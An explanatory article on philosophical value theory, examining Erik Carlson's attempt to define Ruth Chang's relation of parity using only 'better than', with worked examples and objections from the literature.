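# Erik Carlson's "Parity Demystified": defining parity in terms of "better than"

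## What is parity, and what did Carlson find unclear about it?

Parity is a proposed relation between two things that are comparable in value, although neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The idea belongs to value theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what makes things good and how good things compare. The philosopher Ruth Chang put it forward in the late 1990s. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives examples of the hard comparisons she has in mind, such as whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, or whether a career in accounting or skydiving, or an afternoon at the museum or a hike in the woods, is better. Many philosophers doubt that parity exists. Erik Carlson, a philosopher at Uppsala University, asked what it would be if it did exist, without entering that dispute. He defined it using no notion of value except "better than".

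Suppose someone is choosing between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher. The law career may be better, worse, or equally good. These three standard relations can hold between any two items, where an item is anything that can have the kind of value in question, such as a career, an artist or an outcome. A comparison is always made in some respect, so Mozart might be better than Michelangelo at chess, or more creative. For careers, the respect is goodness as a career, which Chang says can be just a list of what matters to the choice, such as pay, interest and time left for a family.

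Philosophers have mostly assumed that if two items are comparable at all, one of the standard relations holds between them. Chang calls this the trichotomy thesis. Carlson (2007) points out in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* that the thesis allows other relations, as long as a standard relation holds whenever one of them does. If the law career is much better, for example, it is better. If the two careers are roughly equally good, either they are exactly equally good or one is slightly better, and so better. Parity is therefore not rough equality in this everyday sense.

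Someone who accepts the trichotomy thesis must call two careers incomparable if none of the standard relations holds between them. In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection she edited, Chang argues against defining incomparability this way. On her definition, two items are incomparable if no positive value relation holds between them, so we can say only how they do not compare. This leaves open which positive relations there are. In the 2002 article, Chang imagines a philosopher who recognises only "better than" and "worse than", and who therefore classes equally good items as incomparable. She thinks that believers in the trichotomy thesis, like this philosopher, have overlooked a relation.

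### The small-improvement argument

The case against the thesis starts from an older argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at a version for preferences in 1954. Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong later used it to argue that some items are incomparable. Chang's version has three premises. Fill in the details of the two careers until it seems right that neither is better, and then:

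1. The law career is neither better nor worse than the philosophy career.
2. The same law career with an extra $1,000 in salary is better than the original law career.
3. The improved law career is not better than the philosophy career.

Premise 1 rules out two of the standard relations. Premises 2 and 3 together rule out the third, being equally good, because anything better than one of two equally good items must also be better than the other. If the careers were equally good, the one improved by $1,000 would be better than the other.

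Premise 1 has drawn the most criticism. Donald Regan objected that such different careers are hard to judge, so we may conclude only that we do not know which is better. Chang replies with a case about taste. A person who tries a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea may find that neither tastes better, and that a more fragrant tea tastes better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what this person could be ignorant of, since the question is only which drink tastes better to them.

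Careers are not like that, and Chang adds a version of the argument that does not depend on how we judge any particular pair. It starts with a law career so badly paid that it is worse than the philosophy career, then raises the pay a dollar at a time until the law career is better. Chang supposes that one dollar cannot turn a career that is worse than a very different one into a career that is better than it. So at some salary in between, the law career is neither better nor worse. It cannot be equal to the philosophy career either, because fifty cents less would then make it worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a one-dollar raise would take it from worse to better. The reasoning looks like a sorites, the puzzle in which no single hair marks the line between bald and not bald, but Chang argues that it is not one.

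Even if all three premises are convincing, they do not establish parity. The careers may be incomparable, as Raz would say. To rule that out, Chang also needs the chaining argument, which holds that comparability survives a series of small changes. The case may also be vague. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, and it may be neither true nor false that the law career is better. Andersson (2017) defends this reading in *How It All Relates*. If it is indeterminate how the careers compare, it is unsurprising that $1,000 does not make one of them determinately better, and people who assert premise 1 have mistaken the lack of a definite answer for the answer "no".

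Chang replies that anyone may settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation, but nobody should flip a coin to settle whether keeping a promise is morally better than bringing about great happiness. Andersson answers that people may be reluctant to flip a coin only because they are not sure that the case is indeterminate. That seems a fair answer, and it leaves the vague reading possible.

### A difference with a size but no direction

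Chang also describes parity positively, in terms of differences in value. A difference can be zero or nonzero in size, and it is biased if it favours one of the items and unbiased if it favours neither. If the law career is better, the difference is nonzero and biased towards law. If the careers are equally good, the difference is zero and unbiased. A zero difference cannot favour either item, so the only remaining combination is nonzero and unbiased, which is how items on a par differ. Incomparable items have no difference in value, not even a zero one.

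Chang thinks that nonzero, unbiased differences are familiar. A traveller might ask how much two routes to London differ in time without asking which is quicker, and the difference between 3 and 5 is 2 whichever number comes first. She concedes that each of these differences has an underlying direction, since one route is quicker and 5 is larger, but suggests that differences in value may have no underlying direction. She compares them to distances, noting that London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, "not 345 northerly air miles". Like distances, unbiased differences can be larger or smaller. A metaphysician and a moral philosopher may differ more in philosophical talent than two metaphysicians who are nearly alike, even though neither person in either pair is more talented than the other.

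Chang also offers a picture, adapted from Adam Morton. Four points form a diamond, with the best item at the top, the worst at the bottom and the other two side by side between them. Morton left the two middle points unconnected to show that they are incomparable. Chang joins them with a horizontal line, which stands for parity. In her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), she suggests that philosophers missed parity because they habitually picture comparable items on a single line.

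The diamond is hard to reconcile with the argument that led to it. If one of the middle items is improved a little, it moves up and is then higher than its neighbour. The top item is also higher than each middle item and off to one side, and Chang counts it as better than both. By the same rule, the improved item should be better than its neighbour, contrary to premise 3. Chang could say that a small rise does not count when the sideways distance is large, but the diamond includes no such rule.

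A numerical model in the thesis works better. It represents the difference between two items as a range of numbers, one for each legitimate way of understanding the value in question. Two items are on a par if the range includes both positive and negative numbers. If the range runs from −3 to 2, an improvement worth half a unit shifts it to −2.5 to 2.5, and the items are still on a par. Chang treats this model as an idealised representation and maintains that parity itself has no analysis.

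### Carlson's objections

Carlson calls Chang's positive account "sketchy and somewhat obscure" and first criticizes its analogy with distance. Unlike length, price or mass, distance is not a property that one item can have more of than another. Glasgow is further north than London, but it cannot be "distancier". Carlson argues that for distance to resemble value, it must reflect some property that the two cities have to different degrees, such as northerliness. But then one city has more of that property than the other, so the difference between them has a direction, which Chang wanted to leave out.

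Distance belongs to pairs of cities, and we can compare the distance between one pair with the distance between another. Carlson grants this in a footnote but says it is of little help, because parity is supposed to rest on a difference between individual items. He dismisses the point too quickly. In her thesis, Chang describes differences in value as abstract entities between pairs of items, and treats the difference between two items as equivalent to their comparison. On that view, a pair can have a difference without either item having more of anything. A relation can have a size but no direction, as distance does, so the objection does not show that parity makes no sense.

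The analogy can establish little. Two cities are apart because they occupy different positions, and everyone knows what a position on the map is, but Chang has no comparable account of what sets two careers apart in goodness when neither is better. Andersson thinks it is difficult to argue for parity from such analogies, since every proposed example of a difference with a size but no direction seems to have an underlying direction. Andersson also notes that Chang does not emphasize these notions in later writings on parity.

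Carlson considers a reply on Chang's behalf, that items on a par differ in something other than how good they are. He asks what would make this a difference in value. Value would need two dimensions, a quantity (how good an item is), which the standard relations would concern, and a "quality", which parity would concern. Because parity excludes the standard relations, Carlson infers that items can differ in quality only if they do not compare in quantity. Meaningful comparison then seems possible only between items of the same quality. This is closer to incomparability than to parity, and Chang would need some further distinction to separate the two.

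This cannot be the right reading of Chang, as her own example shows, so Carlson has refuted a view that she need not hold. Mozart and Michelangelo are both more creative than Talentlessi, a very bad painter she invents. If "better than" requires a shared quality, each of them shares Talentlessi's quality, so they share it with each other and could not be on a par. More generally, if two items were on a par, no third item could be better than both or worse than both, but Chang's diamond has one of each. The fences do not suit ordinary believers in incomparability either, since Morton's diamond also has an item better than both and one worse than both.

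The request for a further distinction is harder to meet. Chang says that items on a par have a difference in value, while incomparable items have none. But in the thesis she also says that two items having a difference is the same thing as their being comparable. Her distinction therefore amounts only to the claim that items on a par are comparable and incomparable items are not, which doesn't help someone who is unsure whether the lawyer's career and the philosopher's are on a par or incomparable.

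### A conditional aim

Carlson therefore sets differences aside and defines parity in terms of "better than", a relation that all parties already use. Carlson claims that if parity exists, roughly as Chang conceives it, then the proposed definition states a necessary and sufficient condition for it, given some plausible assumptions. The paper does not argue that any two items are on a par, or go over Chang's case against the trichotomy thesis. Someone who agrees with Andersson that nothing is on a par with anything could still accept Carlson's conditional claim.

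Carlson published the argument twice, in 2007 in a collection of papers dedicated to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, and in 2010 as "Parity Demystified" in the journal *Theoria*. The objection about distance also appears in the later version, from which Andersson quotes it. Carlson's stated aim is nearly the same in both abstracts, but he writes of defining parity in terms of "better than" in the earlier one and in terms of the standard value relations in the later one. "Worse than" is only "better than" with the items swapped, so the later wording adds at most "equally good".

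## How does Carlson define parity using only "better than"?

Carlson starts from all possible items that can have one particular kind of value. If the value is goodness as a career, these are all the careers anyone could have, including ones nobody ever will. He takes "better than" (written ≻) as given and assumes it is a strict partial order on these items, meaning it is transitive (if a is better than b, and b is better than c, then a is better than c) and asymmetric (if a is better than b, then b is not better than a). A strict partial order can leave pairs unranked, with neither item better than the other.

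When two items are unranked, neither is better than the other, but they might be equally good, on a par or incomparable. We cannot tell which by comparing only the two items, so Carlson looks at how they compare with everything else. Suppose that a law career and a philosophy career are unranked, and that someone keeps improving the law career a little at a time. At first the improved law career may still not be better than the philosophy career. The two original careers are within reach of each other if the improved law career eventually becomes better, but not if no amount of improvement makes it better. Carlson's definition makes this rough idea exact in two steps.

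### The two definitions

The first step is an auxiliary relation, "almost better than", which Carlson writes as ⋟. With ⊁ for "not better than", the definition is:

a ⋟ b if and only if a ⊁ b and either

(i) for every c, if c ≻ a then c ≻ b, or

(ii) for every c, if b ≻ c then a ≻ c.

An item a is almost better than b if a is not better than b, and either everything better than a is better than b, or everything worse than b is worse than a. An item that is better than b meets both of these last two conditions, because "better than" is transitive.

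Carlson notes that the name "almost better" is slightly misleading, because equally good items are also almost better than each other. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, use "almost better" differently, to mean that nearly all permissible preference orderings rank one item above the other.

The second step defines parity, which Carlson writes as ∼:

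a ∼ b if and only if a ⊁ b, b ⊁ a, and there is an item c such that

- c ≻ a and c ⋟ b, or
- c ≻ b and c ⋟ a, or
- a ≻ c and b ⋟ c, or
- b ≻ c and a ⋟ c.

Two items are on a par if neither is better than the other and there is a third item that meets one of two conditions. Either the third item is better than one of them and almost better than the other, or one of them is better than the third item and the other is almost better than it.

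In each of these patterns, c is better than just one of the two items or worse than just one of them. The definition thus rules out equal goodness without mentioning it, much as the small-improvement argument does by adding $1,000 to the law career. But people who think the two careers are incomparable can accept that argument too. Carlson therefore also requires that the slightly improved law career, though not better than the philosophy career, be almost better than it.

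Chang's diamond, for example, does not contain enough items for parity, because neither the top item nor the bottom one separates the two in the middle. We can change this by adding a slightly improved version of the left-hand item that is still worse than the top item and not better than the right-hand one. The only item better than the improved item is the top item, which is also better than the right-hand item. The improved item is therefore almost better than the right-hand item, and the two middle items are on a par.

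### An example with two ladders

A larger example, which is not Carlson's, illustrates the definition. Take two endless ladders of items, a(n) and b(n), where n can be any integer. Within a ladder, higher items are better. An item is better than one on the other ladder exactly when it is at least two rungs higher. The a's might be law careers and the b's philosophy careers, with each rung a slight improvement on the one below. This gives a strict partial order. No two items are each better than the other, and betterness is transitive because two steps of betterness in a row rise at least two rungs, which is enough whether the first and last items are on the same ladder or different ones.

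The items a(0) and b(0) are on the same rung, so neither is better. To see whether they are on a par, we can use a(1) as the third item. It is better than a(0) but not better than b(0), because it is only one rung above b(0). The items better than a(1) are those from a(2) up on the same ladder and those from b(3) up on the other. All of these are better than b(0). So a(1) is almost better than b(0), and a(0) and b(0) are on a par.

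One suitable item is enough, but the ladders contain one for each pattern:

| What c must be like | An example for a(0) and b(0) |
|---|---|
| better than a(0) and almost better than b(0) | a(1) |
| better than b(0) and almost better than a(0) | b(1) |
| worse than a(0), with b(0) almost better than it | a(−1) |
| worse than b(0), with a(0) almost better than it | b(−1) |

If we remove all the links between the ladders, so that no a is better or worse than any b, then a(0) and b(0) are no longer on a par. The items better than a(0) are a(1), a(2) and so on, and none of them is almost better than b(0). For example, a(1) fails condition (i) because a(2) is better than a(1) but not better than b(0), and it fails condition (ii) because b(−1) is worse than b(0) but not worse than a(1). The same reasoning applies further up the ladder and to the other three patterns. a(0) and b(0) are not equally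 good either, because a(1) is better than a(0) but not better than b(0).

The small-improvement argument cannot distinguish these two situations, because a(1) is better than a(0) but not better than b(0) whether or not the ladders have links. The definition depends on whether further improvement ever produces something better than b(0).

### The formal properties of parity

Carlson could find nothing in Chang's published work about the logical properties of parity, so he asked her, and she told him that she understands it as symmetric, irreflexive and nontransitive. Parity is symmetric if, whenever a is on a par with b, b is on a par with a. It is irreflexive if nothing is on a par with itself. By "nontransitive" Carlson means neither transitive nor intransitive, so if a is on a par with b, and b with c, a may or may not be on a par with c.

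Chang (2021), in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, later stated the same three properties in print, adding that an item is not on a par with itself because it is equally good as itself. Nontransitivity matters to her response to a puzzle of Derek Parfit's, in which a series of apparent improvements leads from a population with excellent lives to a vast one whose members have lives barely worth living. Chang thinks that some populations in the series are only on a par with the ones just before them. Since parity is not transitive, populations further apart in that part of the series can still be better or worse than one another.

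According to Carlson, Sven Danielsson assumed in an unpublished 2005 manuscript that parity is an equivalence relation, that is, reflexive, symmetric and transitive, as "equally good" is. Carlson finds this implausible, and it does not fit Chang's cases. The original law career and the law career with an extra $1,000 are both on a par with the philosophy career. If parity were symmetric and transitive, the two law careers would be on a par with each other, but the one with the extra $1,000 is better.

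Carlson's relation is symmetric, because swapping a and b only changes the order of the four patterns and leaves the requirement that neither item is better unchanged. It is also irreflexive. For a to be on a par with itself, some item would have to be both better and almost better than a, or a would have to be both better and almost better than some item. Neither is possible, because "almost better" excludes "better".

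A symmetric and irreflexive relation such as parity cannot be transitive if it holds between any items. Suppose that it holds from x to y. By symmetry it also holds from y back to x, so transitivity would make x bear the relation to itself, which irreflexivity rules out. The ladders, with their links restored, provide a failure of transitivity that involves three different items. We already know that a(0) is on a par with b(0). b(0) is also on a par with a(1), because b(2) is two rungs above b(0), and so better than b(0), but only one rung above a(1), and so not better than a(1), although everything better than b(2) is better than a(1). Yet a(1) is better than a(0), so a(0) and a(1) are not on a par.

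Andersson arrives at the same three properties by elimination. He sorts relations by whether they are reflexive, symmetric and transitive, which gives eight combinations, three of them impossible. "Equally good" has one of the remaining combinations, "better than" and "worse than" share another, and he finds no convincing basic value relation for two more. That leaves one combination, so a fourth basic relation, if there is one, would most probably be irreflexive, symmetric and nontransitive.

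But incomparability also has these properties. Nothing is incomparable with itself, and if the two ladders without links are incomparable, then a(0) and a(1) are both incomparable with b(0) but not with each other. A definition of parity must give it the right formal properties, but a definition that does so could still capture the wrong relation.

The pair a(1) and b(0) also raises a difficulty, because the definition puts them on a par even though a(1) meets both conditions for being almost better than b(0). Everything better than a(1) is better than b(0), and everything worse than b(0) is worse than a(1). Carlson remarks at the end of his paper that an item meeting both conditions is arguably at least as good as the other, and that it is very doubtful whether this is compatible with parity. If he is right, the definition counts too many pairs as on a par wherever items are ordered like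 the ladders. Changing the size of the gap does not help. If an item had to be a hundred rungs higher to be better than one on the other ladder, a(99) and b(0) would raise the same difficulty.

### Why the domain must include all possible items

To show that parity is not intransitive either, Carlson uses a domain of five items, a, b, c, d and e, where d is better than a, e is better than b, and nothing else is better than anything. On his definition, a, b and c are all on a par with one another. For example, neither a nor c is better than the other, and d is better than a, so a and c are on a par if d is almost better than c. d is not better than c, and condition (i) requires everything better than d to be better than c. This is trivially true because nothing is better than d.

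This result is odd because c is neither better nor worse than anything. If any of the five is incomparable with the others, it should be c, yet the definition puts c on a par with all of them. It also puts every other unranked pair in this domain on a par.

Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, makes a similar point with three items, x, y and z, where z is better than x and there are no other rankings. Carlson's definition puts x and y on a par, again because nothing is better than z. On Rabinowicz's own account, two items are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. But it could be impermissible to prefer either x or y, or to be indifferent between them, and he would then call them incomparable. Without z, there is no third item, so Carlson's definition implies that x and y are not on a par, even if it is permissible to prefer either one. Rabinowicz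 notes that these cases depend on placing no special restrictions on the domain.

The first of these problems affects finite domains in general. Suppose that a and b are unranked and that some item is better than a but not better than b. If we move from that item to better and better ones that are still not better than b, we must eventually reach a last one, because the domain is finite. Everything better than this last item is better than b, trivially so if nothing is better than it. The last item is therefore almost better than b, so a and b are on a par. Similar reasoning applies to worse items. In a finite domain, then, two unranked items are on a par whenever a third item is better or worse than just one of them, which leaves almost no room for incomparability.

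The ladders without links escape this only because they have no top item. If the ladder of a's stopped at a(100), nothing would be better than a(100), so a(100) would be almost better than b(0). The definition would then put a(0) and b(0) on a par, although no links connect the two ladders.

This is why it matters that Carlson's items include all possible ones, not just those that exist or that someone is choosing between. There may be a best law career that anyone has had, but a slightly better one is presumably possible. The problem would return for any kind of value with a ceiling, if different items could reach the ceiling without being ranked against each other. Danielsson proposed a necessary condition for parity that would exclude such cases. It requires a slightly better version of one item that is unranked against the other, and a further item that is better than both (or the same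 arrangement below them). Carlson acknowledges that this condition resembles his own definition, which does not require any item to be better than both.

His conclusion about intransitivity does not depend on the five-item domain. If we add a third endless ladder, c(n), and apply the two-rung rule between all three, then a(0), b(0) and c(0) are all on a par with one another, for the same reason that a(0) and b(0) were. In this domain, every item has something better than it and something worse than it.

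## Does the definition pick out the cases Chang has in mind?

A definition of parity can go wrong by leaving out pairs that are on a par or by letting in pairs that are not. Carlson argues that his does neither, given six premises. In plain words, they are:

1. If two items are on a par, neither is better and they are not equally good.
2. If exactly the same items are better than a as are better than b, and exactly the same items are worse, then a and b are not on a par.
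3. If a and b are on a par, then some item is better than every item that is better than exactly one of them, or some item is worse than every item that is worse than exactly one of them.
4. If one item is better than another, every chain of successively worse items leading from the better to the worse is finite.
5. If a and b satisfy the definition, they are comparable.
6. If two items are comparable and none of the standard relations holds between them, they are on a par.

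Premise 1 is part of what Chang means by parity. Premise 2 is plausible because two items that compare in the same way with every possible item are arguably equally good. According to Rabinowicz, Joshua Gert held instead that items are on a par only if they compare in the same way with every third item. Rabinowicz rejects this because a slightly improved version of one item need not be better than the other.

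Carlson calls the items described in premise 3 "superior" and "inferior" items. To defend the premise, he assumes that for any item a, some possible item is much better or much worse. If a and b are on a par and c is much better than a, then c is also better than b, because items on a par are fairly similar in value. Any item that is better than a but not better than b therefore cannot be much better than a, and Carlson infers that c is better than that item too.

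This inference treats differences in value as if they added up like lengths, which someone who believes in parity need not accept. In the earlier example of the two ladders of careers, an item is better than one on the other ladder if it is at least two rungs higher. b(2) is two rungs above a(0), and a(1) is only one rung above a(0), but b(2) is not better than a(1). Premise 3 is still true of the ladders, because a(3) is better than everything that is better than exactly one of a(0) and b(0). The premise requires only that some item be far enough above both a(0) and b(0), or far enough below both.

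### Why items on a par satisfy the definition

The first four premises imply that any two items on a par satisfy the definition. Suppose that a and b are on a par. Premise 1 implies that neither is better, and premise 2 implies that some item is better than exactly one of them or worse than exactly one of them. Suppose also that they have a superior item, and that d is better than a but not better than b.

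If everything better than d is better than b, then d is almost better than b, and it is the third item that the definition requires. If not, some item e is better than d but not better than b. Since e is also better than a, it is better than exactly one of the pair, so the superior item is better than e. We can repeat this argument with e in place of d. Each repetition yields either an item that is almost better than b or a better item that is still worse than the superior one. By premise 4, this sequence of better items must end, and its last item is better than a and almost better than b.

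If no item is better than exactly one of the two items a and b, then some item d is worse than exactly one of them, say a. Everything better than b is also better than a, and therefore better than d. So b is almost better than d, while a is better than d, and the definition is satisfied without any climbing. If the pair has an inferior item instead of a superior one, the same reasoning applies with "better" and "worse" swapped.

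### What if value varies continuously?

The climb ends only because of premise 4, which fails for any kind of value that varies continuously. For example, if longer pleasures are better than shorter ones, then between any two pleasures of different lengths there is always a third that is better than one and worse than the other.

Carlson's remedy is to sort the items into classes that do form a discrete series. He compares this to cutting the real numbers into intervals, such as the numbers above 0 up to and including 1, and those above 1 up to and including 2. Any two different numbers fall into different intervals if the intervals are narrow enough. He then says that if the items form a continuum, "better than" has the same structure as "greater than" among the real numbers. But of any two different real numbers, one is greater. If items had this structure, one of any two different items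 would be better, and no two would be on a par.

The remedy makes more sense if we apply it chain by chain. Law careers might form one continuum and philosophy careers another, with some law careers unranked against some philosophy careers. We can model this by giving each ladder a rung for every real number. Whether a(0) and b(0) are on a par then depends on a detail of the rule linking the ladders.

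Suppose first that an item must be *more than* two units higher to be better than one on the other ladder. Then a(2) is not better than b(0), but everything better than a(2) is better than b(0). So a(2) is almost better than b(0), and a(0) is on a par with b(0).

Now suppose that a lead of exactly two is enough. Then a(2) is better than b(0), so the third item must be below a(2). With a(1.9), condition (i) fails because a(1.95) is better than a(1.9) but not better than b(0). Condition (ii) also fails, because b(−0.01) is worse than b(0) but not worse than a(1.9). The same happens with any other item below a(2), and the remaining patterns in the definition fail for similar reasons. So a(0) and b(0) are neither on a par nor equally good.

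It is hard to believe that two careers could be on a par under one of these rules but not the other, so the definition needs the remedy. If we keep only the careers at every tenth of a unit, a(1.9) is the last law career that is not better than b(0), even if a lead of exactly two is enough. That puts a(0) and b(0) on a par, and any finer division gives the same result. But a coarse division can mislead. If a(2) represents every career above a(1) up to a(2), it represents a(1.5), which is not better than b(0), although a(2) is. The definition would have to require that a pair pass the test on every sufficiently fine division. Carlson does not explain how to divide a partly ranked domain into chains and intervals using only "better than", so this repair makes his definition less simple than it looks.

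### Why items that satisfy the definition should be on a par

In the other direction, suppose that a and b satisfy the definition. It follows immediately that neither is better than the other. Carlson says that they are not equally good either, because the relation he defines is irreflexive. Irreflexivity alone doesn't show this, because it only rules out an item's bearing the relation to itself, and two different items can be equally good. He also needs the principle that equally good items are better than the same things and worse than the same things. This is a small addition, since the small-improvement argument already relies on the principle to rule out equal goodness.

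By premise 5, a and b are comparable, and by premise 6 they are on a par. Premise 5 is much harder to defend than premise 6, and Carlson defends it with a version of Chang's chaining argument.

### The chaining argument

Chang supposes that none of the standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo with respect to creativity. She imagines a series of sculptors from Michelangelo down to Talentlessi, the very bad artist, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is better than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang then appeals to the principle that if two very different items are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. So Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the next one, and so on up to Michelangelo.

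Chang accepts that the principle has exceptions. Suppose one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If two people have 10 and 9 units of well-being in one outcome, and 9 and 10 in the other, the outcomes are incomparable. Giving the first person one more unit in the second outcome makes it better than the first, so a small change has made them comparable. Chang therefore restricts the principle to comparisons in which we balance one respect against another. She also notes that many small changes in one respect can bring in a new value. If a lawyer's salary rises bit by bit from $82,000 to $515,600, the lawyer may join the upper class, and the careers then differ in more than pay.

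On the ladders, Carlson's use of the argument starts with a(2), which is better than b(0) and therefore comparable with it. a(1) is only slightly worse than a(2), so it is also comparable with b(0), and one more step shows the same for a(0). In general, he starts with an item that is minimally better than the third item in the definition, meaning that nothing lies between them, and works down to a, which Premise 4 guarantees he can reach.

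Carlson admits that the first step is the most controversial. a(2) is better than b(0), but none of the standard relations holds between a(1) and b(0), so anyone who accepts the trichotomy thesis will reject the step from the first pair to the second. He strengthens the argument by pointing out that every minimal improvement of a(1) is better than b(0), whichever respect it improves.

Even the strengthened argument makes two assumptions. First, it assumes that something is better than the third item, which is false in Carlson's five-item domain. Second, it assumes that at least one minimal improvement is a small change in one respect, and the requirement that nothing lie in between does not guarantee this. On the ladders, nothing lies between a(1) and b(3), so b(3) is minimally better than a(1), although it is a different kind of career two rungs up. The argument works there only because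 a(2) is also a minimal improvement on a(1).

### Is the argument a sorites?

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, presents Chang with a dilemma. If "comparable" is vague, the chaining argument looks like a sorites, no better than an argument that losing one hair at a time can never make anyone bald. If "comparable" is precise, anyone who thinks that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable must think that some small change along the series makes the difference between comparable and incomparable. Chang's principle rules this out, so relying on it begs the question against them. If she could establish the principle in some other way, the rest of the argument would add nothing against their view.

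Chang replies to the charge of vagueness that some arguments of this form are sound. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number gives another, so every number reached this way is a natural number. She adds that "comparable" does not seem to come in degrees as "bald" does, though she isn't sure this settles the matter. Her main defence is the argument about coin flips, which is meant to show that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of any standard relation. She says that if all three definitely fail to hold between them, it could be indeterminate whether they are comparable only if there were a fourth relation.

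This does not answer Elson. On the view he describes, Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable, and the vague border lies further down the series, between sculptors who are worse than Mozart and sculptors who are incomparable with him. For a sculptor on that border, it is indeterminate whether he is worse than Mozart, so the standard relations do not all definitely fail. Elson can also explain why Chang's principle is so appealing, since a principle of this kind always seems true of a vague word. He does not claim to have proved that the argument is a sorites. That would require knowing that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, which is in dispute.

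A different objection, in Andersson's *Parity and Comparability* (2016), is that the principle begs the question and leaves very little room for incomparability. Andersson's 2017 thesis gives the reasoning. Any difference between two items seems to consist of a finite number of small differences, each in one respect. Mozart is comparable with himself, so if no small change can produce incomparability, we can change him step by step into Michelangelo and conclude that the two are comparable, without mentioning Talentlessi. The same reasoning makes any two items comparable, except in cases governed by a rule like the one about well-being.

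Every valid argument has premises that imply its conclusion, so that alone is no fault. But this argument relies almost entirely on one principle, which Chang supports mainly by its intuitive appeal. The result is also awkward for Carlson, because if everything is comparable, premise 6 implies that any two items are on a par unless one is better or they are equally good. He could then have used that much simpler definition of parity, without "almost better than".

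*Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (Boot 2008) explains how a small change might make two comparable options incomparable. Suppose that career B scores 5 for salary and 10 for working environment, and career C scores 1 and 5. C is worse in both respects, so we can compare the careers without weighing salary against environment. If C's salary score rises to 6, C is better paid but still has the worse environment, and we can compare the careers only by trading one respect off against the other. Believers in incomparability doubt that this trade-off is possible. Chang therefore assumes what they dispute when she considers only cases in which we can balance the respects.

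If an item has to be 1,000 rungs higher to be better than one on the other ladder, then a(999) is better than a(0) and almost better than b(0). The definition therefore puts a(0) and b(0) on a par, as it does for any finite gap. Someone who agrees with Raz could accept all these rankings and still say that a(0) and b(0) are incomparable. On this view, a superb law career is better than a dismal philosophy career, but we can't infer anything from that about the hundreds of careers in between. Both sides can accept the same rankings, so the rankings can't settle whether the definition is right.

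Carlson concedes that premise 5 has no obvious defence without the chaining argument, and that if premise 5 is false, the definition does not state a sufficient condition for parity. He adds that Chang needs the argument too, so its failure might considerably weaken the case for parity. That is true of Chang's case, but a person can believe in parity for other reasons. Rabinowicz, for example, argues that parity is conceptually possible but declines to defend the chaining argument, which he thinks comes dangerously close to a sorites.

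### Could there be a fifth relation?

Premise 6 is that parity and the three standard relations are the only basic ways in which items can be comparable. Chang accepts this but calls it a substantive matter on which philosophers can disagree. Carlson finds that she gives it little support. Rabinowicz's account, for example, allows many more relations.

If premise 6 is false, Carlson can fall back on replacing "on a par" in the first three premises with "comparable, but in none of the standard relations". Premise 1 is then trivially true, and he thinks that premises 2 and 3 remain plausible. Together with premises 4 and 5, they imply that the definition picks out this broader relation. He would be content with that result, but the definition could no longer distinguish parity from a fifth relation, if there is one. The fallback also depends on premise 5, so it doesn't help against Elson or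 Andersson.

### An improved item that is still on a par

Carlson ends by showing that his premises contradict a principle that would be natural to accept, which he labels (2∗): if everything better than a is better than b, then a and b are not on a par. He finds this somewhat surprising. Suppose two items are on a par, and we climb from one of them, as before, to an item h that is not better than the other item, b, although everything better than h is better than b. If b were better than h or equally good, it would be better than the item we started from, which is on a par with b. By the chaining argument h and b are comparable, so by premise 6 they are on a par.

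On the original ladders, a(1) and b(0) are such a pair. Carlson thinks this need not worry believers in parity, as long as a weaker principle, (2∗∗), is true. (2∗∗) adds the condition that everything worse than b is also worse than a. As far as he can see, (2∗∗) is consistent with his other premises. But a(1) and b(0) meet both conditions and are on a par by the definition.

The conflict between (2∗∗) and the definition extends beyond the ladders to any domain that contains parity and in which every pair on a par has an inferior item as well as a superior one. Let h and b be on a par, with everything better than h also better than b. If everything worse than b is worse than h, the pair violates (2∗∗). If not, a descent from b through items that are not worse than h ends at a last such item, d. Everything worse than d is worse than h, and everything better than h is better than b, and so better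 than d. So h and d meet both conditions of (2∗∗). They are also on a par by the definition, because climbing from b leads to an item that is better than d and almost better than h. The climb and the descent both end because every pair on a par has a superior and an inferior item.

Believers in parity have good reason to give up (2∗∗). In the small-improvement argument, a(1) corresponds to the law career with the extra $1,000 and b(0) to the philosophy career. If (2∗∗) were true, a(1) and b(0) would not be on a par. None of the standard relations holds between them either, so by premise 6 they would be incomparable. A small raise would then turn two careers that were on a par into incomparable ones, which the chaining argument rules out.

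## If parity can be defined, is it still a fourth basic relation?

Suppose that Carlson's disputed premises are true and that his definition fits all and only the pairs of items on a par. Chang maintains that parity is a fourth way for items to compare and that it is "sui generis", or of its own kind. This could mean at least three things:

- Parity is a further way of being comparable, so two items can be comparable even if none of the standard relations holds between them.
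- Parity is undefinable, so no description in terms of other relations fits all and only the pairs on a par.
- Parity is fundamental, so no other relation explains what it is for two items to be on a par.

A relation can be defined and explained in terms of another and still be a further relation. For example, we can define "sibling" using only "parent": two different people are siblings if someone is a parent of both. Like Carlson's definition of parity, this one describes how two things are related to a third. It also explains what siblings are, because sharing a parent is what makes people siblings. But siblings are not each other's parents or children, so being siblings is a further way of being related.

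If Carlson's definition works, it refutes only the claim that parity is undefinable. He still assumes that parity is a further way of being comparable, since one of his premises is that none of the standard relations holds between items on a par.

### Can we accept both parity and the trichotomy thesis?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Carlson as someone who has argued that we can accept both parity and the trichotomy thesis. If Carlson is right, parity is compatible with one version of the thesis, which Joshua Gert defended in 2004. Gert held that any further positive value relation we might want to use "can be defined in terms of the three traditional relations".

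Chang rejects the version of the thesis on which, if two items are comparable, one of the standard relations holds between them. A single pair on a par is a counterexample to this version, however we define parity, so Carlson's definition cannot reconcile parity with it.

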